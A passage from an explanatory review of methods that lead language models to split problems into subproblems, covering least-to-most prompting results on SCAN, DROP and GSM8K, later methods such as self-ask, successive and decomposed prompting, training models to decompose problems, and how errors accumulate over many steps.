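The 83-point gap reflects more than the effect of solving subproblems in order, because the eight splitting exemplars also gave the model information about the command language that the chain-of-thought prompt lacked. One of them splits "look around right thrice and walk" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". This is the pattern that makes the length split hard. The exemplar shows which shorter commands to translate first, though it doesn't give the translation.

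The chain-of-thought failures suggest that this mattered a great deal. All five that Zhou and colleagues printed contain an "around … thrice" phrase. The model correctly split each command at "and" or "after", but then tried to translate that phrase in one step. In four of the five, it applied only one of the two repetitions. For example, it turned "run around left thrice" into 3 repeats of a turn and a run instead of 12. A chain of thought that first translated "run around left" might well have avoided this. The team did not test chain-of-thought exemplars with these intermediate commands, so the experiment can't separate the value of the two-stage procedure from that of showing the model how to split commands.

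The team also chose the fourteen translations deliberately, to cover the meaning of every construction in the language. This affects the comparison with earlier systems, some of which had reached 100% on SCAN by combining neural networks with symbolic rules. Those systems trained on more than 15,000 examples and had to learn the grammar from them. Least-to-most prompting used only 22 exemplars in total, but someone who already knew the grammar wrote them.

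The script that expanded the answers is less of a concern. All three prompting methods used the same notation, so it gave least-to-most prompting no advantage. The team also replaced the script with another prompt, which expanded 99.7% of a sample of 1,000 expressions correctly and would leave the overall accuracy above 99%. But the notation makes the task easier than it was for Lake and Baroni's networks, which had to write up to 48 actions one after another and stop at the right point. In the notation, "* 4 * 3" is barely longer than "* 3". The length split tests long outputs as well as new combinations, and the notation removes most of the difficulty of producing long outputs.

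Even so, the result showed that a general-purpose model with no training on the task could apply a few rules to thousands of new combinations almost without error, provided the prompt showed it how to break down each command. This was not obvious in 2022.

### Questions about passages

DROP is a reading benchmark in which many questions require arithmetic. For example, a passage might state that 18.2% of a town's adults are in their forties, and the model might have to find the percentage who are not. In least-to-most prompting, the model first generates a subquestion about the percentage who are in their forties, answers it with the figure from the passage, and then subtracts that figure from 100. Zhou and colleagues used 5,850 numerical questions, of which 1,862 were about American football games, and wrote separate prompts for the football questions and the rest.

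| Model | Passages | Direct answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Least-to-most (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| code-davinci-002 | Non-football | 58.78 | 74.77 | 82.45 |
| code-davinci-002 | Football | 62.73 | 59.56 | 73.42 |
| text-davinci-002 | Non-football | 49.40 | 60.80 | 74.20 |
| text-davinci-002 | Football | 54.40 | 57.40 | 63.40 |
| 540-billion-parameter model | Non-football | 56.54 | 63.84 | 79.24 |
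| 540-billion-parameter model | Football | 60.47 | 67.35 | 69.98 |

Least-to-most prompting came first in all six rows, by margins ranging from less than 3 points to more than 15. The rows for text-davinci-002 cover 500 questions of each kind. The passages are ordinary prose, with no artificial grammar for the exemplars to cover.

On football passages, code-davinci-002 did worse with a chain of thought than when it answered directly. The other two models did better with a chain of thought, so written steps can help with football questions. The paper doesn't explain why code-davinci-002 did worse.

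Differences between the exemplars may account for some of least-to-most prompting's 14-point lead. The team described the chain-of-thought prompt as the least-to-most prompt with its steps merged, but the printed prompts differ in other ways too. In one football exemplar, the question is how many points the Ravens had at halftime. The passage in the chain-of-thought version mentions a 10–7 lead, and the solution copies the 10. The least-to-most version leaves out the score, and its solution adds 7 points for a touchdown and 3 for a field goal. Only the least-to-most prompt therefore shows the model how to turn scoring plays into points.

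For the non-football questions, the two prompts have no passages in common, and one of the three passages in the chain-of-thought prompt is about football. The least-to-most prompt also included five or six additional exemplars showing how to split a question. Least-to-most prompting consistently scored higher across three models, so splitting probably helps on DROP, but the prompts differ too much to determine by how much.

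In 13 of the 20 failures that the team examined, the model answered a subproblem wrongly. In 4 others it had split the question badly, and in the remaining 3 the benchmark's own answer was wrong. One passage gave 3.64% of residents as belonging to another race and 2.18% as belonging to two or more races. Asked for the second figure, the model added the two together and got 5.82%. It then correctly subtracted this from 100, but the earlier mistake made the final answer wrong.

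### Math word problems

Least-to-most prompting had a much smaller advantage on GSM8K word problems. Zhou and colleagues used the one-pass version and gave each method a single exemplar, a two-step problem about Elsa's and Anna's apples. They then sorted the test problems by the number of steps in the reference solution. By this measure, every problem with three or more steps was harder than the exemplar.

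| Steps in the solution | Chain of thought (%) | Least-to-most (%) | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 76.68 | 74.53 | −2.15 |
| 3 | 67.29 | 68.91 | +1.62 |
| 4 | 59.39 | 59.73 | +0.34 |
| 5 or more | 39.07 | 45.23 | +6.16 |
| All problems | 60.87 | 62.39 | +1.52 |

The overall lead of 1.5 points amounts to about 20 of the 1,319 test problems. Almost all of the benefit comes from the longest problems, which fits the aim of the method. The paper gives the gain on those problems as 15.77%, but that is relative to the chain-of-thought score, and the difference in accuracy is about 6 points. The lead doesn't grow steadily with problem length, though, since it is smaller on four-step problems than on three-step ones.

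Chain of thought did better than least-to-most prompting on two-step problems. These problems may need so little planning that writing a plan only adds another chance for error. On longer problems, a list of questions may keep the model from skipping a step. The experiment doesn't test either explanation directly.

The team also tried to get the best possible score out of each method, with exemplars chosen from GSM8K's own training problems.

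| Prompt | GSM8K (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Direct answer, no exemplars | 16.38 |
| Direct answer, 4 exemplars | 17.06 |
| Chain of thought, 1 exemplar | 60.87 |
| Chain of thought, the 8 exemplars of Wei and colleagues | 61.18 |
| Least-to-most, 1 exemplar | 62.39 |
| Least-to-most, 7 splitting and 4 solving exemplars | 68.01 |
| Chain of thought, 4 exemplars from GSM8K | 68.61 |

The advantage disappeared with these prompts. Zhou and colleagues pointed out that most test problems then needed no more steps than the exemplars did, so they required little easy-to-hard generalization. This explanation is reasonable, and it implies that someone who can supply exemplars as hard as the real problems has little reason to use two stages on this kind of task.

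An earlier version of the paper had put least-to-most prompting more than 5 points ahead of chain of thought, at 68.01% to 62.77%. But one of the four chain-of-thought exemplars contained a mistake. The question was how much change Sandy gets from a twenty-dollar bill after buying drinks, and the solution gave the cost of the drinks, $17, as the answer. When the team added the missing subtraction, chain of thought gained nearly 6 points and moved slightly ahead. Fixing one step in one exemplar thus had a larger effect than the choice between the two methods. This is also a reason for caution about the DROP results, where the exemplars differ much more.

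The GSM8K and DROP scores exclude most arithmetic mistakes, because a script recomputed the equations in the model's text before scoring. For example, it changed "123 − 22 = 100" to "123 − 22 = 101". The script treated all methods the same way, so the comparisons are fair in this respect. However, the scores measure how well the model set up calculations, and its accuracy without the script would have been lower.

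### When the model splits a problem badly

Splitting a word problem is harder than splitting a list of words, because each problem needs its own plan. Several GSM8K failures began with a bad list of subproblems. In one problem, someone buys two packs of four razors at $4 each, gets the second pack free, and uses a $2 coupon, and the model has to find the price per razor. The model's only subproblem was the same question for one pack, which is no easier and doesn't lead to the answer. The model solved the problem after the team supplied better subproblems: the full price of two packs, the price after the offer, the price after the coupon, and the number of razors.

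A split can also be too coarse. In another problem, Tom travels 200 kilometers a day for four days. Over the next two days combined, he travels 30% of that four-day total. The model's first subproblem covered the whole week. The model took 30% of a single day's travel for each of the two days and got 920 kilometers instead of 1,040. Zhou and colleagues suggested asking about the four days first and then about the two.

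They found that code-davinci-002 could solve nearly all the GSM8K problems it had failed if they gave it a correct decomposition. This suggests that planning was the main obstacle on GSM8K, whereas on DROP it was more often answering the subproblems. However, a person who writes a decomposition for a failed problem already knows how to solve it, and the right subquestions reveal much of the solution. In the razor problem, the subquestions specify which discounts to apply and in what order.

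There were exceptions. In a problem about a cinema trip, Aiden and 12 friends meet 7 more friends, and each of them saves a seat. The model counted 19 seats, leaving out Aiden, and more detailed subproblems did not correct this misreading. In a problem about the angles of a triangle, the subproblem was sensible and the model set up the right equation, S + 2S + 3S = 180, but it gave the solution as S = 15 instead of 30.

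Zhou and colleagues also acknowledged that examples of how to split problems do not transfer well from one domain to another. Examples that split math word problems don't teach a model to split commonsense questions, so each new domain needs a new prompt. Some problems are hard to split at all. For instance, a problem that is naturally solved by setting up an equation may have no sequence of subproblems that each take one arithmetic operation.

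By contrast, the two tasks with the largest gains, last letters and SCAN, each have a rule for splitting that works for every problem and can be shown in a few exemplars. Both rules are regular enough for an ordinary computer program to follow, and the team noted that a program could solve symbolic tasks like the letter puzzle perfectly at any length. On such tasks, the model only has to carry out the plan shown in the exemplars, whereas on a word problem it must also find the plan, and the exemplars help with that only as far as the new problem resembles them.

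## Later methods for choosing and solving subproblems

Zhou and colleagues used the same exemplars for every question, had the model list all the subproblems before it answered any, and wrote a new pair of prompts for each kind of task. Most later methods drop one of these choices. The first appeared within months, and in 2026 several teams began to train models to split problems instead of prompting them to.

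### Exemplars chosen for each question

SCAN has about 20 words and 20 grammar rules, so a handful of exemplars can cover the whole language. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) adapted least-to-most prompting to two harder tests of compositional generalization, CFQ and COGS. In CFQ, the model translates questions into SPARQL, a database query language, and in COGS it translates sentences into logical formulas. CFQ uses more than 50 database types and relations, whose names a model can't guess, and COGS uses hundreds of verbs, so one prompt can't show everything the model needs.

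The other difficulty is that phrases in CFQ have no fixed translation. For example, "a art director" (CFQ's English is machine-generated) becomes `?x0 art_directed M0` in one question and `?x1 a art_director` in another. In SCAN, "walk twice" always has the same translation, so a model can translate it separately and reuse the result.

Drozdov and colleagues called their method dynamic least-to-most prompting. It has three stages:

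1. A series of prompts gets the model to parse the sentence, finding its clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases, which gives a tree of parts.
2. A program compares this tree with the trees of stored training examples and picks exemplars that together cover as much of it as possible. For CFQ it picks between 4 and 35 from a pool of 1,000.
3. The program turns the tree into a series of simpler but complete sentences, such as "What was directed by M3", and the model translates them in order, with the earlier translations in view.

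Because each subproblem is a full sentence, its phrases keep some of the context that determines their meaning.

The method translated 95.0% of CFQ test questions correctly with code-davinci-002, the model Zhou and colleagues used for their main results. The best earlier system scored 90.9% after training on the full set of about 96,000 examples, roughly a hundred times the size of the pool. On COGS the method scored 99.2%, slightly below the 99.5% of a specially trained system.

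Drozdov and colleagues also compared prompts on 500 CFQ questions. Plain exemplars scored 80.8%, chain of thought 87.2% and dynamic least-to-most prompting 94.4%. The first two used a majority vote over 16 answers, while dynamic least-to-most prompting gave a single answer and ran more than twice as fast as chain of thought. But the researchers chose the chain-of-thought exemplars by shared words instead of by sentence structure, so the 7-point lead reflects both better-matched exemplars and solving subproblems in order. Dynamic least-to-most prompting also needs a set of parsing prompts written for each dataset, which is more work than writing the 22 exemplars for SCAN.

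### Choosing the next question after the last answer

For some questions, one can't list all the subproblems in advance. For example, to find the country where the manufacturer of the roller coaster Lost Gravity is based, one first has to learn that the manufacturer is Mack Rides before asking where Mack Rides is based.

Press, Zhang and colleagues studied such questions in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). They found that GPT-3 models often knew both facts but failed to combine them, and they measured this failure as follows:

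compositionality gap = (questions with both facts right but the combined answer wrong) / (questions with both facts right).

Suppose a model knows both facts needed for 60 of 100 questions and answers 36 of those 60 correctly. The gap is the share of the 60 it gets wrong, 24/60 or 40%, which is about what Press and colleagues found for GPT-3. Larger models knew more single facts, but their ability to combine facts did not improve any faster, so the gap did not shrink.

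*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirmed that the gap exists in newer models, including some from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. Its tasks apply one function f and then another, g. For example, f might map a book to its author and g an author to a year of birth. An example counts toward the gap if the model can get from x to f(x) and from f(x) to g(f(x)), but fails when it has to go straight from x to g(f(x)). The paper measures the gap as a share of all examples, which would make it 24% in the case above, so figures from the two papers aren't directly comparable. The prompts show only inputs and outputs, with no written steps, so the gap applies to direct answers.

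Press and colleagues' remedy, self-ask, is a few-shot prompt whose exemplars break a question into follow-up questions and answer them in turn. The model first writes whether it needs follow-up questions. It then writes one follow-up question and an intermediate answer, and repeats this until it can give the final answer. Each new question can use the earlier answers because they are all in the same text. Fixed labels mark the follow-up questions and intermediate answers, so a program can pause the model after each follow-up question, send the question to a search engine and insert the result.

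On Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-step questions that Press and colleagues wrote, self-ask without search scored 57.6% and chain of thought scored 46.4%, a difference of 14 questions. On two larger benchmarks, self-ask led by about a point or less, so asking explicit questions may add little to a chain of thought that already states the intermediate fact.

Successive prompting separates the asking from the answering. Dua, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions*, alternate between two prompts. One contains the passage, the original question and all the earlier subquestions with their answers, and the model replies with the next subquestion. The other contains the passage and only that subquestion, and the model answers it. For "Who kicked the longest field goal in the first half?", the exchange goes like this:

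| Subquestion | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| What are all the field goals in the first half? | 12-yard, 42-yard and 33-yard |
| What is the largest of these values? | 42-yard |
| Who kicked the 42-yard field goal? | Matt Bryant |

The model then writes that there are no more questions to ask and gives the final answer. A program looks up exemplars for each step by their similarity to the current question, whereas a chain-of-thought prompt uses one set chosen for the whole question.

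Dua and colleagues tested the method on DROP, the reading benchmark that Zhou and colleagues also used. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and took exemplars from 300 annotated DROP questions and a large set of artificial questions about Wikipedia tables. The scores are F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

| Method | F1 on DROP |
| --- | --- |
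| Direct answer | 24.9 |
| Chain of thought | 27.6 |
| Successive prompting, model does the arithmetic | 29.9 |
| Successive prompting with a calculator | 31.9 |

The lead over chain of thought is 4.3 points with the calculator and 2.3 points without it, so nearly half of the 4.3-point lead comes from better arithmetic.

Because the two stages are separate, the team could replace either with a fine-tuned model. With only DROP annotations as exemplars, the prompted version scored 30.8. Using a fine-tuned model to write the subquestions raised this to 31.4, and using one to answer them instead raised it to 40.3. Fine-tuning both gave 51.3, against 45.9 for the best competing system with similar training data. Better subquestions helped little until the answering model was also fine-tuned, when they added 11 points. This fits what Zhou and colleagues found on DROP, where most failures began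 with a wrong answer to a sensible subquestion.

Looking up exemplars also caused errors. In DROP questions, the word "not" often calls for subtracting a percentage from 100. When asked how many personnel in a group were *not* civil servants, the prompted model tried the same subtraction with a head count of 1,176 and answered 1,111. The program had matched exemplars to the wording of the question without regard to the passage.

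### A separate prompt or tool for each kind of step

Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, went further and gave each kind of subproblem its own prompt. A prompt called the decomposer produces one step at a time and labels it with the name of a handler. The handler may be another few-shot prompt, a further decomposer or an ordinary program, such as a search engine. A controlling program passes the results back. To take the fourth letter of each word in "Herbert Alexander Simon", the steps are:

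| Step | Handler | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List the words | Splitting prompt | Herbert, Alexander, Simon |
| Find the fourth letter of each | Letter prompt | b, x, o |
| Join them with spaces | Joining prompt | b x o |

GPT-3 was bad at finding a letter by its position, so the letter prompt also splits its task into subproblems. It first gets a numbered list of the letters, (H, 1), (e, 2), (r, 3), (b, 4) and so on, and then picks the letter numbered 4.

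The last-letter experiment of Zhou and colleagues did not show whether the separate requests mattered or only the order of the steps. Khot and colleagues came closer to answering this by comparing decomposed prompting with a chain-of-thought prompt that spelled out the same procedure in one text, including the numbered letters. They also adapted least-to-most prompting in the same way. Decomposed prompting was more accurate than both, and its accuracy stayed close to 100% as the lists grew to five words, while the chain-of-thought prompts lost accuracy.

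The handlers' prompts also gave more examples of each skill. The handler for looking up an item in a numbered list had six short examples and the one for splitting had four, with each prompt covering only its own skill. The chain-of-thought prompt had three long examples that mixed these skills. Khot and colleagues present this as a strength of the method, since a short prompt has room for more examples of a hard step. But because the examples differed, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of keeping each step in its own context.

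A decomposer can also call itself. To reverse a list, it splits the list in half, reverses each half in the same way and joins the halves in the opposite order. Once a piece has only about three items, an ordinary chain of thought reverses it. With this method, an older GPT-3 model could reverse lists longer than the three to five items in its exemplars. Writing out the same recursion as a single chain of thought failed because the text became too long and convoluted. Least-to-most prompting can also use recursion, but the model has to list every subproblem at the start and then find the right earlier answers in its prompt.

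For questions that need several facts from Wikipedia, Khot and colleagues sent each subquestion to a search engine and had the model answer from the results. This worked better than searching with the original question in every setting except code-davinci-002 on HotpotQA, one of the three datasets, where the two methods did about equally well.

Their largest gains on arithmetic came from changing how the answer was extracted, not from decomposing the problem. Scripts usually find the answer in a chain of thought by looking for the words "answer is", which some correct chains don't contain. When a second prompt extracted the answer instead, accuracy rose from 78% to 95% on MultiArith and from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K. These scores are close to those Kojima and colleagues reported for chain-of-thought exemplars. The second prompt therefore seems to have recovered answers the model had already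 worked out, so counting the 14 to 17 points as better reasoning would be misleading.

### A plan from a single instruction

*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that, unlike all those above, needs no exemplars. It replaces "Let's think step by step" with an instruction to understand the problem, devise a plan, and carry out the plan step by step. The model writes the plan and the solution in one reply. A longer version of the prompt adds instructions to list the relevant quantities and take care with intermediate calculations.

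The idea of using a plan came from examining the wrong answers that "Let's think step by step" produced on a sample of GSM8K problems. Some contained arithmetic errors, some skipped a necessary step, and most misunderstood the problem. A plan should help mainly with skipped steps.

On six sets of arithmetic problems, the 2022 model text-davinci-003 averaged 70.4% with the old instruction, 76.7% with the longer plan-and-solve instruction, and 77.6% with handwritten chain-of-thought exemplars. On GSM8K, the plan-and-solve instruction raised accuracy from 56.4% to 59.3%. It reduced skipped steps and arithmetic slips but not misunderstandings, as expected, since a model that misreads a problem will base its plan on that misreading.

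Developers who build models into software mostly write the plan themselves. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, collected 57,640 prompts from public code on GitHub and used a language model to label the techniques in them. Spelling out the steps of a task accounted for 10.34% of the techniques found, and asking the model to find the steps accounted for 0.56%. A program usually performs the same task repeatedly, so its author can work out the steps once. The collection leaves out prompts designed for agents, which plan and use tools over many turns, so it may understate how often models now do their own planning.

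### Training models to split problems

Except for the fine-tuned version of successive prompting, the methods described so far do not change the model's weights. Current models have already been trained extensively to solve problems by a chain of thought, and a prompt that imposes a different procedure can conflict with that training. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition mathematics in *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*. They used one prompt to have the model list subproblems and another to have it solve them in order and then solve the original problem.

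Without training, most of the models that the team tried did worse with this method than with an ordinary chain of thought. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 42.7% to 40.2%, and that of the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 5.6% to 0.4%.

Liang and colleagues then trained both stages with reinforcement learning. For each training problem, the model wrote four lists of subproblems and attempted eight solutions with each list. A solution earned a reward if its final answer was correct. A list earned a reward mainly for leading to at least one correct solution. Each list also had to contain at least three subproblems. Without this minimum, the model stopped writing useful subproblems and solved the original problem instead.

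After training, Qwen3-4B scored 46.1%. The paper reports a gain of 8.6 points over chain of thought, but the chain-of-thought model's score had fallen from 42.7% to 37.5% during its own reinforcement learning. The gain over the model before any of this training is 3.4 points. When the team trained on only the hardest problems and allowed longer answers, ordinary chains of thought reached 49.9% and divide-and-conquer 51.3%. The advantage was larger, 81.6% against 76.9%, when one correct answer in 32 attempts was enough. Different lists of subproblems seem to lead the model to try a wider range of approaches.

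Only 42.6% of the trained model's solutions explicitly worked through every subproblem it had listed. When the team rewarded only solutions that did, the share rose to 92.1%, but average accuracy fell from 51.3% to 45.2%. The model apparently did better when it could treat the subproblems as suggestions than when it was trained to work through all of them.

In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) use subquestions only during training. They first train one copy of a model as a decomposer, rewarding it if its subquestions help a second copy solve the problem at least once in several attempts. Then they train a reasoner on the same problems. If the reasoner fails too often at a problem, it tries again with the subquestions, and they train it to produce the successful solutions from the question alone,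 which is all it gets at test time.

On eight sets of math problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 20.9% before training, 23.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 26.5% with the decomposer's help. Doubling the number of attempts in ordinary training did not help (23.2%). For three other models, the decomposer's help improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by only about one percentage point.

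Training improved the decomposer's subquestions. On four benchmarks, the chance of at least one correct solution in several attempts was 38.2% with the trained decomposer's subquestions and 34.2% with those of an untrained one. This comparison does not show whether the untrained decomposer's subquestions help or hurt compared with having none. The trained decomposer usually wrote two short, rather vague questions. For a problem about students in two clubs, one was how to apply "principles of set theory". A version rewarded for its average success rate, with no reward for format, wrote out the solution instead of subquestions.

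Chen and colleagues also tried putting the subquestions into every prompt, in training and in testing. The reasoner did better for the first 100 training steps and then stopped improving. They attribute the stall to its dependence on the subquestions.

Prompted decomposition worked better on tasks that involve software tools. In *D-CORE*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on requests that take several dependent calls to outside functions. In one request, a user wants to set a travel budget of 50,000 Chinese yuan, but the budget function accepts only dollars. The model reasoned at length about the conversion, then called the conversion and budget functions at once, with a placeholder for the dollar amount. Xu and colleagues use the term "lazy reasoning" for this pattern, in which the model second-guesses itself at length but does little to divide the task. Giving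 the model a manually written decomposition raised its accuracy.

To teach the skill, they had the model split training tasks with the help of correct solutions and reason about each part separately. They then joined the parts into one continuous chain of thought. They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 of these chains, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The trained model splits the budget request into two subtasks, calls the conversion function, waits for the result ($7,142.86) and sets the budget.

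| Training method | Model | Test | Before (%) | Ordinary reinforcement learning (%) | With decomposition (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Competition math | 5.6 | 8.2 | 10.4 |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Competition math | 42.7 | 37.5 | 46.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Eight math sets | 20.9 | 23.4 | 26.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | BFCLv3 (function calls) | 66.3 | 65.9 | 77.7 |
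| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | τ-bench (customer service) | 29.0 | 31.5 | 47.6 |

The gains are much larger for tool use than for mathematics. One reason may be that a tool task consists of separate actions, and the second often can't start until the first has returned a result. The source of the decomposition also matters. In the work of Xu and colleagues, people wrote the decomposition that helped the untrained model, while the models of Liang and colleagues had to write their own. When Qwen3-8B split the D-CORE training tasks without reference solutions or examples, 73.8% of the splits succeeded, and the trained model scored 20.3% on τ-bench, well below the original model. With both reference solutions and examples, the figures were 93.2% and 37.1%.

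These models are all small by 2026 standards, so the results don't establish that a leading model would gain as much or that decomposition prompts would harm it.

### One shared context or several

The methods also differ in what the model's context contains while it solves a subproblem. In least-to-most prompting, self-ask, plan-and-solve prompting and the trained methods of Liang and of Xu, the context includes the earlier work. In successive prompting and decomposed prompting, the model that answers a subquestion receives only that subquestion and any passage or documents that come with it.

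A shared context is safer when later steps depend on details that the subquestions leave out. In the field-goal example, the last subquestion was "Who kicked the 42-yard field goal?" If another player had kicked one of the same length in the second half, the answering model could not have identified the right one, because the subquestion omitted "in the first half". CFQ has the same problem with phrases whose meaning depends on context, so Drozdov and colleagues used whole sentences and kept the earlier translations in the prompt.

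The drawback of a shared context is that everything in it can influence the next step. As far as Khot and colleagues could tell, this is why the written-out version of list reversal failed. Separate contexts keep irrelevant text away from each step and let developers test or replace one component at a time, as Dua and colleagues did with their answering model. But a wrong answer can still spread to later steps. For example, if the splitting prompt leaves out a word, every later handler receives the shortened list.

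For their Wikipedia questions, Khot and colleagues limited each search to one subquestion but included the original question and all the retrieved documents in the final prompt. The last step could therefore use details that the short intermediate answers had left out.

The case for separate contexts is stronger when the input is very long. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab store the input as a variable in a Python session instead of placing it in the prompt. The model writes code to search the text or split it into pieces, and it can call itself or a smaller model on any piece. Each call starts with an empty context, and its result is stored in a variable. This is close to the recursive form of decomposed prompting, except that the model decides how to divide the text, without handlers written in advance.

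In one of their tests, the model must find all pairs of entries in a long list that meet some condition, so it has to use nearly every line many times. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an F1 score below 0.1% when it read the list directly and 58% when it worked recursively. On short inputs, reading the text directly worked slightly better. A model that can handle the whole text at once gains little from dividing it, and each division may separate facts that need to be considered together.

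## How finely to divide a problem: accumulated errors, checking and cost

Dividing a problem makes each step easier, but it also adds steps that can go wrong. In the simplest model, each of n steps is right with probability p, the steps are independent, and mistakes are never corrected. The whole answer is then right with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and 100 steps, this probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

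Solving the formula for n gives the longest task a model can complete with success rate s: n = ln s / ln p. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in p can greatly increase n. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends this to 693 steps, although a test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point.

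The last-letter scores of Zhou and colleagues allow a rough estimate of p. Going from four words to twelve adds eight words, so the implied success rate per added word is the eighth root of the ratio between the two accuracies:

- Least-to-most prompting: (0.740 / 0.940)^(1/8) ≈ 0.97
- Chain of thought, same example lists: (0.318 / 0.842)^(1/8) ≈ 0.89

At these rates, accuracy halves about every 23 words with least-to-most prompting and every 6 words with a chain of thought.

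The error model fits the results only loosely. If every word carried the same risk, chain-of-thought prompting would get a little over 60% of four-word lists right, but it got 84.2%. This is probably because it joins all the letters in one step, which gets harder as the list grows, so 0.89 describes how fast accuracy declines rather than the reliability of any particular step. Least-to-most prompting does work word by word, but some of its failures came from treating the first word as a list it had already solved, which can happen only once per list. Its earlier answers also stay in the prompt, so a mistake in one can affect everything after it.

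### When mistakes spread and when they don't

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied how mistakes spread in multiplication. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on scratchpads was nearly perfect on the problem sizes it had trained on but failed completely on larger ones.

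The team then compared every intermediate value with the correct one. They called a wrong calculation from correct inputs a local error, and a correct calculation from wrong inputs a propagated error. Propagated errors were usually more common, so one error tended to make several later values wrong. But the model could still reach the correct answer after a mistake. When it correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, its working contained at least one mistake 82.3% of the time, perhaps because it had memorized some products.

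Dziri and colleagues also proved that accuracy falls exponentially with the number of steps, under certain assumptions. Their argument for repeated steps allows for some recovery. Suppose a model on the right track makes an error with probability ε at each step, and a model on the wrong track gets back with probability c. Its chance of being right after n steps is

sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁),

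which approaches c/(c + ε) instead of zero. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.001, the limit is 9%. With c = 0.09, it is 90%. Dziri and colleagues treated recovery as a matter of luck, so c was much smaller than ε and long tasks were almost hopeless. For a model that checks its work, c depends on how well it checks, and the pessimistic conclusion no longer follows automatically.

### The best number of steps

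Dividing a problem helps when large steps are disproportionately hard, but hurts when each step adds a risk of its own, such as a copying mistake. If the risk of error grew in proportion to the size of a step, dividing would make almost no difference, since two steps with a 1% risk each are about as risky as one with a 2% risk.

A toy calculation, not taken from any of the papers, shows how the two effects combine. A problem contains 20 units of work, and a step with w units goes wrong with probability 0.002 + 0.002w².

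| Number of steps | Risk of error per step (%) | Whole answer right (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80.2 | 20 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 84 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 92 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 90 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 81 |

If a is the fixed risk, b the coefficient of w² and W the total work, the best number of steps is about W√(b/a). Doubling the work doubles this number. For a model with b a quarter as large, the number is halved, unless a is also a quarter as large, in which case it stays the same.

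Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, found that as language models' chains of thought got longer, accuracy rose and then fell. The best length was longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. They also proved these relationships in a simple theoretical model that balances accumulated error against the difficulty of a single step. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives a best length in another way and notes that Wu and colleagues' explanation depends on specific assumptions about how error grows with difficulty.

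It is hard to tell from ordinary benchmarks whether length itself causes errors. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), the accuracy of reasoning models on two sets of simple word problems peaked at two or three steps and then declined. But models may write more steps for harder problems, which alone would make long chains less accurate. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) controls for difficulty by comparing several chains for the same question. On math benchmarks, the shortest chain was more accurate than a random one by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 points, depending on the model. Across all benchmarks, the longest chain was less accurate than a random one by 5.4 to 18.8 points. Length may still be a result of faulty reasoning rather than its cause, since a model tends to keep writing after its reasoning has gone wrong.

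Training seems to push models towards a best reasoning length. According to *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), different reinforcement learning algorithms led to similar final lengths for a given model and task. Within the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, stronger models settled on shorter chains. Wu and colleagues also saw chains get shorter as accuracy improved, whereas DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer ones as training went on. Both results are possible if a model can start out either above or below its best length.

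### How earlier mistakes cause later ones

Under the pⁿ model, the hundredth step is as reliable as the first. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the language model receives one or more of the words and must add their numbers to a running total.

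The first tests used one word per turn and direct answers. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The models could easily look up a number or add two numbers as separate tasks, but they had trouble doing both while keeping track of the total.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. With a perfect history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the text wasn't the main cause of their decline. Accuracy fell as the history contained more mistakes, and larger models were no less vulnerable. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.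 Language models learn to continue text plausibly, and when the earlier text is full of mistakes, a plausible continuation contains more of them.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because of reinforcement learning, or because the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started each calculation afresh. Showing a non-reasoning model only the most recent turns also helped. This is possible here because the current total contains everything the model needs. Asking models to check their previous totals gave mixed results, because the checks used up the available text length and contained mistakes.

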